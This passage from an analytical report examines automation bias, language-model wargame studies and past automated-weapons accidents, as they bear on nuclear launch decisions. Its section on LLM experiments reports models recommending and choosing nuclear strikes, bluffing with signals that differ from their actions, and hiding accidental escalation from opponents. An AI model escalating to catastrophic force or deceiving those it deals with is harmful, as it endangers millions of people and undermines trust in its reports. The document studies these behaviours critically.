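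Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a much larger test of automation bias, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore leave an officer more prone to automation bias than no introduction. This evidence is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people knew and did not assign some of them to learn more. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways.

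Their experiment also included human advisers, a comparison missing from the thesis. Describing the adviser as highly competent affected people's decisions whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Part of the thesis's result may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser with a good record. That would make the bias less specific to machines, but no less dangerous if states gave one piece of software the influence that several officers have now.

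Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined the broader question of how accurate people and AI are together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was modest, at about 0.23 standard deviations, and combinations did worse on decision tasks than on tasks such as writing.

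The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%, apparently because people could tell when to rely on the AI. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached only 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

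So an officer with good software may be less accurate than the software alone. If software became better than officers at assessing warnings, the officers' corrections might make the assessments less accurate on average. If the officers were better, the software might help them, as it did with the birds. Nobody has published a comparison for missile warning, so nobody outside the military can say which case would apply.

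Even if the software were more accurate on average, that would be the wrong reason to remove the officer. Suppose the software misses 1% of real attacks and gives 100 false alarms for every million harmless signals. An officer checks each alarm and correctly rejects 90 of the 100 false ones, but also rejects 4% of the alarms that come from real attacks. Together they would miss about 5% of attacks, five times as many as the software alone, but give a tenth as many false alarms. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis involved ordinary tasks in which no single mistake was catastrophic, so their averages don't show which arrangement is better for nuclear warning.

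### How well volunteers stand in for leaders and crews

These experiments resemble different parts of the warning chain, and each differs from the real task in an important way.

| Experiment | Participants | Closest real task | Main difference from that task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Nuclear Biscuit | Students and Washington policy professionals | Authorizing a launch | Players knew that nobody would die |
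| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 2,957 American adults | Choosing among options presented by advisers | First use in a conventional war, with no missile warning |
| The undergraduate thesis | 113 people, mostly without relevant expertise | Assessing a warning and authorizing a launch | A pre-emptive strike, with all the evidence on one page |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Assessing a sensor report | Aircraft instead of missiles, and no team to consult |

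Researchers have occasionally run experiments on officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear country, and it affected whether they thought their leaders would order such a strike.

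This is evidence that officials' nuclear preferences also depend on context, although a politician who listens to voters isn't necessarily making a mistake. It doesn't show that officials are as sensitive as the public to the order of options, or as easily misled by an AI. The officials in the sample don't command nuclear forces, and the question was about first use, not a response to a warning.

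Daniel Post, a researcher on *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* and former nuclear strike advisor at STRATCOM, argues that such findings apply to leaders because every nuclear decision involves a human mind. That is a good reason to expect effects in the same direction, but not of the same size. Leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, and anyone might think harder when millions of lives are really at stake. But Paul (2026) warns in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* that mental shortcuts cause particular trouble in crises, when information is incomplete and the consequences are grave. Surveys cannot reproduce that pressure, and even a convincing virtual reality simulation can do so only in part.

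The launch rate in one experiment is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the thesis, 8.8% of people without an AI launched in the test crisis, compared with two-thirds or 90% in the Nuclear Biscuit. This is probably mainly because the scenarios differed. The indicators in the thesis looked fairly harmless, whereas players in the Nuclear Biscuit heard that missiles were already on their way. Neither rate is an estimate of how often people in general would launch.

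Volunteers may resemble presidents more closely than they resemble warning crews, because a president is usually a layperson in missile warning and may have had little practice. A student or president who has never thought about the options may be influenced by how an adviser presents them. But presidents are a tiny and unusual group, and nobody can infer from an average how a particular president would behave.

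Warning crews work as a team, compare displays at several command posts and see harmless signals all the time. No published experiment has given such a crew a mixture of correct and mistaken advice from an AI. Their experience might protect them from trusting mistaken advice, as seeing a single failure seems to have protected participants in the thesis. But a checklist that told them to accept the software's assessment could make them more likely to act on its mistakes. A crew that followed rules like Petrov's could relay a false alarm even without automation bias.

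## Experiments on language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also given the role of leader or adviser to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to generate text. In these experiments, how readily a model chooses to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the scenario, the rules and the language of the prompt. None of the studies described here tests whether a model can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

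Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such studies in 2024, a set of wargames in which models controlled invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known experiment is a tournament run by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, and reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

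The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and more accurate missiles, while the other had 347 warheads but a much larger army. Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

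In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then made its own. Each move consisted of a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards.

The models chose their actions from 30 options. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne's program gave each option a score:

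| Score | Options |
| --- | --- |
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strike |
| 850 and 950 | Two threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
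| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers |

The rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of all-out attack gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A game could end in conquest, surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. Even without the scoring formulas, a model had access to the changes in territory after each turn.

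No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, but it may partly reflect competent play, because under his rules a model could only lose ground by conceding.

Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once it was making serious nuclear threats or using nuclear weapons, most of its actions went further than it had announced.

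GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often under a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its most escalatory action per game rose from 175 to 900. In the last turn of the minerals game, it wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

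Payne suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to avoid harmful answers, and that this training made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. He cannot check this from outside the company. The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways. In one, the models were told that hesitating meant annihilation, and in another, that defeat would destroy their government. If deadlines do have this effect, it matters for launch on warning, where every decision has a deadline of a few minutes.

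### What the 95% counts

News coverage of the tournament often cited a figure of 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear signalling. In the same release, Payne says that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets.

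Payne reports that in 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In 20 games, at least one side took an action scoring 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signals. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

The figure for tactical use may be somewhat too high. The two threats of all-out attack also score above 450, so a game could count as nuclear use when a model had only made a threat. Payne mentions three such threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Some of the actions at this level may also have been accidents the models did not choose. Payne has put his full results online, so others could check the count.

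The 95% is also a share of games, not of decisions. Payne lists only 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides' final moves in all 21 games were at that level, the total would be about 11% of the tournament's 658 moves.

Another statistic differs between the paper and *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay published the same day. The essay states that opponents backed down 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper 25% is the rate after all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. The paper gives the rate for tactical use as 18% in one place and 14% in another. All these rates are low, but the 14% is based on only 28 cases, in four of which the opponent backed down.

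### Accidents that could only escalate

Payne added random accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action and technical failure. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or more, the program could replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The probability was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

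These accidents could never make an action milder, which biases the results towards escalation. Real failures can also reduce escalation, for example when a broken communications link stops an order from reaching the launch crews. The bias is hard to remove from the results afterwards, because an opponent that saw an accidental escalation might escalate deliberately in response.

Accidents caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the program raised both to an all-out attack (1000). Only Gemini chose an all-out attack. Payne explains this in the paper, but a table there still shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in 14% of its games, and some footnotes describe the attacks as GPT-5.2's choice.

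Claude's record of no all-out attacks also involved some luck. Payne reports that Claude reached exactly 850 ten times, and from there an accident of two or three steps would have led to an all-out attack. If all three sizes of accident were equally likely, the chance of at least one such attack in those ten moves was between about 30% and 65%. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 ever chose an all-out attack, and the difference between Claude's 0% and GPT-5.2's 14% is therefore not evidence that Claude was more restrained.

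Payne does not appear to have replied publicly to this criticism or defended his decision that accidents could only escalate a crisis. His essay had already disclosed, however, that all-out attacks happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice".

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and wargaming researcher Andrew Reddie argue that such games provide data on language models but not on how people would behave in a crisis. They think it is unsurprising that the models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach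 the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked many more questions but much simpler ones. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis or conflict and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

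The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the crisis scenarios, they could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force.

Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and each of the other models did so in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, and together with recommendations of use they made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%), so a single average would hide much of its behavior.

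The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. Each model answered each crisis prompt five times, and all five answers matched 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If an adviser consulted DeepSeek only once, it could therefore recommend a nuclear threat that it would not have recommended on another try.

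Some of this variation comes from the method. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's answers. Reducing the randomness would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily better, since a model that made the same mistake every time would be perfectly consistent.

The models' advice also varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences aren't necessarily a bias, since countries' nuclear policies differ and some threaten to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack. When the models advised China, their reasoning often mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

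High-pressure wording had smaller effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information, which is often the best response to an uncertain warning. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed option, with conditions attached.

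### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decision to launch. Rian Touchent, a researcher at Sorbonne University and the French institute INRIA, ran each combination of nine models, four languages and three versions of the same game 30 times.

In the game, two countries compete for a fictional resource. Only the model's country has nuclear weapons, so the other cannot retaliate. The model reads a fixed history of nine rounds and makes the last move, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The model's country is losing badly in one version, tied in another and about to win without a launch in the third. A launch guarantees victory in all three. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

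The table shows how often some of the models launched, with English first and Japanese second.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

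Running the simulation in Japanese made all three Claude models less likely to launch in at least one version, and did the same for Gemini Pro in the version where the launch was unnecessary. GPT-5.2 and the models not shown (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched most of the time in every language. Other languages sometimes made a launch more likely. When Gemini Pro's country was winning anyway, the model launched in 53% of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

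Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet and the version of the game in which its country was winning. With an English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning therefore affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. Adding the instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction contained no new information about the game.

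Claude often mentioned moral costs or human lives when reasoning in Japanese, and less often when reasoning in English. In English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs where it mentioned them, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims than English texts do. However, he could not inspect the training data, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

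### One model, very different launch rates

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, so it shows how much the results depend on the test:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice in a single crisis, with five options | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | 17% of games |
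| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against another model | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move against a defenseless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

Payne's figures again include threats of all-out attack and may include accidents. They are also counted per game, and a model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each game. Even so, one could use these results to describe GPT-5.2 as either very cautious or very aggressive. No single launch rate can describe a model, and the launch rates of human volunteers also varied greatly between scenarios.

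It is also unclear whether people would have done better, because none of the three experiments gave its scenarios to human players. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national-security experts play the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the original claim, which Touchent quotes, is only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The game had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether experts or models are more willing to use nuclear weapons.

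Developers have since released stronger models than any tested here, so the specific rates may already be out of date. Greater general ability does not guarantee restraint or consistency, and the new models would need the same tests, as would any version a military had adapted with its own instructions and data.

### How to test for false alarms

All these experiments measure what a model chooses to do in a given situation, which corresponds to advising or authorizing. Like the launch rates in the Nuclear Biscuit, the results do not show how well a model would assess a warning.

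Payne's first-strike scenario was the closest thing to a warning test. Each side was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Claude's reasoning included the points that its intelligence was only of moderate confidence and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude's first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. In another game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Claude's response resembles Petrov's, but nobody can score it as correct because the scenario doesn't specify whether the warning was true.

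The accidents come close to a second test of how accurately the models judged their opponents' intentions. Payne found that models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, and that no model told its opponent when it had escalated by accident. However, the models had little evidence for telling accidents from deliberate escalation. Claude often deliberately escalated further than it had signalled, so the assumption that an unexpected escalation was deliberate would often have been right.

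A proper test would give models and warning crews the same mix of simulated attacks and false alarms, which would also supply the missing human baseline. Each case would contain what a crew might see, such as satellite and radar reports, messages from other command posts and recent political news. The model would estimate the probability of an attack before recommending a response, so testers could score its estimate separately from its tendency to recommend a launch.

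Pairs of nearly identical cases would be especially useful. In one, a display might show 200 incoming missiles while the satellites and radars detect nothing, as in November 1979. In the other, the sensors would confirm the missiles. If a model gave both cases the same probability of attack, its estimates would not reflect the most important evidence. Testers could also put the same signals in two scenarios, one set on a calm day and the other during a war, and check whether the wartime estimate was higher by about as much as Bayes' rule requires.

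In such a test, the probability that missiles are in the air is the same whether the prompt is in English or Japanese, so a model whose estimate changed with the language would be making an error. Touchent's launch decisions, by contrast, have no agreed right answer, because they depend partly on how much weight a decision-maker gives to human lives.

The test cases would have to be new, since accounts of Petrov and the 1979 alarm are probably in the models' training data and the models might recognize them. The test would also need many cases. Even if a model made no errors on 76 independent false alarms, the same number as the benchmark's crisis scenarios, we could only conclude from the 3/n rule that its error rate was probably below about 4%.

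Even an AI that could only veto launches would have to be tested on cases of real attack as well as false alarms, because a model that vetoed every launch would make no mistakes on false alarms.

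## The record of automated weapons and launch systems

Outside wargames, armed forces have for decades given machines a large part in real firing decisions, mostly to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Some of the worst mistakes led to official inquiries that produced detailed timelines. There is less evidence about automated nuclear launch. The best-known system, built by the Soviet Union, has never had to operate in a war, so outsiders can judge only its design.

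### Perimeter

Perimeter, the partly automatic system for retaliating after the death of the Soviet leaders, was informally known as the Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that it went on combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich had worked out its problems. Public accounts come largely from retired officers like him, and they suggest roughly this sequence:

1. During a crisis, the Kremlin or the General Staff switches the system on.
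2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers approve, command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving ICBMs.

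The description of the third and fourth steps comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* reports that three officers were on duty and that the ICBMs would have launched even if their own crews were dead. The officers' approval was therefore the last human decision.

Accounts differ on the sensors. Beudot lists light, air pressure and ground tremors. Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine* quotes a 1992 interview in which General Varfolomei Korobushin named light, air pressure and radioactivity. The difference matters because a large meteor can produce some of the same effects as a nuclear explosion. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a blinding flash, a shock wave and a tremor, but no radioactivity. Sensors for light, air pressure and tremors could all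 have given a false alarm at once, which would be a common-cause failure. The check for dead communication links was a further safeguard, though a weaker one in wartime, when conventional bombing could also cut them.

It is also unclear how much discretion the officers had. IEEE Spectrum describes a real choice, which a 25-year-old junior officer might have had to make. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* says the officers had to authorize a launch if the system was active, contact with the leadership was lost and a nuclear strike had taken place. On that account, they were more like an American launch crew checking an order than a president deciding whether to give one. In either case, they would have relied on the system's own sensors and had nobody senior to ask.

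David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* reports that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version, without the duty officers, and rejected it. Yarynich thought that the version they built made a hasty launch less likely. A leader with an unconfirmed warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This reduces M, the harm from waiting in the launch formula, so the leader should demand stronger evidence before launching. The argument works even though the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, because it was the Soviet leader who needed reassurance. But Perimeter also moves part of the risk of error from the leader to the sensors and a few officers in a bunker.

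The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Some American strategists want to copy the system, but outsiders can't verify his claim or tell whether the current version still needs an officer's approval.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the sensor data recorded by Aegis with what the crew had reported.

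According to the recordings, the airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The equipment contributed to the first error. When the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian military, the identification supervisor selected it on his console. The device that queried aircraft transponders did not follow the selected target automatically, so it kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor attributed that reply to the airliner and announced that it was an F-14.

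The second error was human. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The ship's senior air-defense officer passed this on to Captain Will Rogers without checking his own display. The officer later said he had no reason to doubt men he had worked with. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

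About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the missile's impact. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and during that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

Other people judged the aircraft correctly. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, considered the aircraft harmless, partly because it was emitting no military radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

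Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that this one was approaching during a battle and ignoring warnings.

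Crowe's objection shows the limits of Aegis's accuracy. The system detected and tracked the airliner correctly, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, and the radar operators could not even judge its size. Assessment therefore still depended on people. More accurate altitude information would have removed one reason to fire, but several others would have remained.

An earlier failure to defend against an attack had also made American captains more willing to fire. In 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The change probably made a similar failure less likely, but it also lowered the threshold for shooting at something harmless.

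### Two aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait, 2003

In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft because the software misclassified them. Patriot is an air defense system that can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when its descent matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found those criteria far too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. They then fired,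 killing both men aboard the Tornado.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. They also lacked information from other units because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This finding is compatible with the British criticism because the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at identifying false alarms.

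Commanders then kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. This human check failed in the second accident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

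Hawley, an Army psychologist, had urged caution about automatic mode since 1992, so the accident supported a view he already held. His explanation is still plausible. The officer could have prevented the launch by doing nothing, but he apparently didn't realize that his order would cause one. A human check gives little protection if the person doesn't know what the machine will do next.

### An error rate, for once

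The 2003 war also produced figures that are missing for nuclear warning. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American units, including the two against allied aircraft.

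| Question | Count | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many threatening ballistic missiles did Patriot fail to engage? | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| How many American Patriot engagements were against allied aircraft? | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| How many coalition flights did Patriot shoot down? | 2 of about 41,000 | About 1 in 20,500 |

The last two rates describe the same accidents. Patriot almost never shot at a friendly aircraft, but there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of its engagements. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate about one in a million observations or lower.

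The base-rate problem in missile warning also applies to Patriot, whose 82% success rate depended on Iraq firing missiles during the war.

Because the counts are small, the true share of engagements against friendly aircraft could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and nine successful detections are compatible with a miss rate as high as 28%. The figures also describe the system in 2003, and the Army later developed new software to correct many of the problems the war had revealed.

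Some of those problems were already known. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify targets, but the developers did not fully fix the fault and the operators' training did not include its lessons. Apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army more confident in automation. As with a warning chain's clean record, the lack of accidents did not show that the system was safe.

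### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation.

According to Janes (2020), the crew of a mobile Tor-M1 missile launcher had moved it and failed to realign it with north. The *Factual Report* by Iran's aviation authority states that this added 107 degrees to the direction of everything the operator saw. The sensor had detected a real aircraft, a departing airliner southeast of the launcher and flying northwest. The operator's display showed it to the west-southwest, flying northeast towards Tehran, so it appeared to be arriving from the direction of Iraq.

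The procedures could still have prevented the shootdown. According to the Iranian report, as quoted by World of Aviation, an operator who cannot reach the coordination center and receives no order to fire is not authorized to fire. The operator fired anyway. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said afterwards that the man had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh had an interest in making the mistake seem excusable, and the rule applied regardless of how much time the operator had.

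*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) placed more of the blame on the chain of command. It argued that the unit's immediate superiors should have noticed such a large misalignment, and that Iran had focused on the operator to avoid examining wider military failures. Canada had lost many citizens and residents, so it was not a neutral party either. But its argument is hard to dismiss, because the error displaced every target by the same angle, so checking the position of one known aircraft against another radar would have exposed it.

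### What carries over to nuclear warning

| Case | Correct in the machine's data | Wrong in the machine's data | What people got right | What people got wrong | Time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | Climb, course and civilian code | A military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground | One officer suggested an airliner; the captain of the Sides saw no threat | Reported a diving F-14 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
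| Tornado | A real aircraft's track | Classified it as a missile | Queried the transponder | Fired without waiting for the flight path to change | About 1 minute |
| F/A-18 | Nothing about the supposed missile | Reported a missile that didn't exist | Added a second look after the first accident | Made the launchers ready in automatic mode | Unknown |
| Flight 752 | A real aircraft | Direction off by 107 degrees | Had a rule against firing without an order | Misaligned the launcher, misidentified the airliner and broke the rule | 10 seconds, by a commander's account |

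These cases do not show that people or machines are generally better at deciding when to fire. The crew of the Vincennes would have understood the situation more accurately if they had trusted their data more, whereas the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much. A general instruction to trust automation, or to distrust it, would have prevented one accident and made the other more likely.

Access to separate information is a better guide to whether people will catch a system's errors. In 1979, officers rejected a false attack warning at NORAD within a minute because they could see data straight from the sensors. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a weak connection to other units, and the operator in Tehran had a faulty link to his coordination center. Software that merges every nuclear warning sensor into one assessment could therefore make officers worse at catching its errors, unless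 they can still see the original data.

On the Vincennes, Rogers relied on spoken reports and did not read the altitude himself, a problem that better sensors would not solve. A president would similarly learn about an attack from a briefing, so an accurate assessment could be distorted before it reached him or her. Showing the president a few critical facts directly might help, but only if the display also showed how uncertain those facts were.

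Nuclear warning crews also face short deadlines. In Blair's timeline, they have three minutes to report their confidence, which is close to the time Rogers had. The Tornado would probably have been reclassified correctly given a little more time, even with the same equipment. This strengthens the case for nuclear forces that can survive an attack, because leaders then have more time to check a warning.

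However, the readiness of air-defense crews to fire on weak evidence does not show how readily a president would launch, because the balance of harms is very different. A ship's captain who waits too long may lose the ship and its crew, while a mistaken shot usually destroys one aircraft. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, and a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate if it waits. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, whereas nobody can recall an ICBM.

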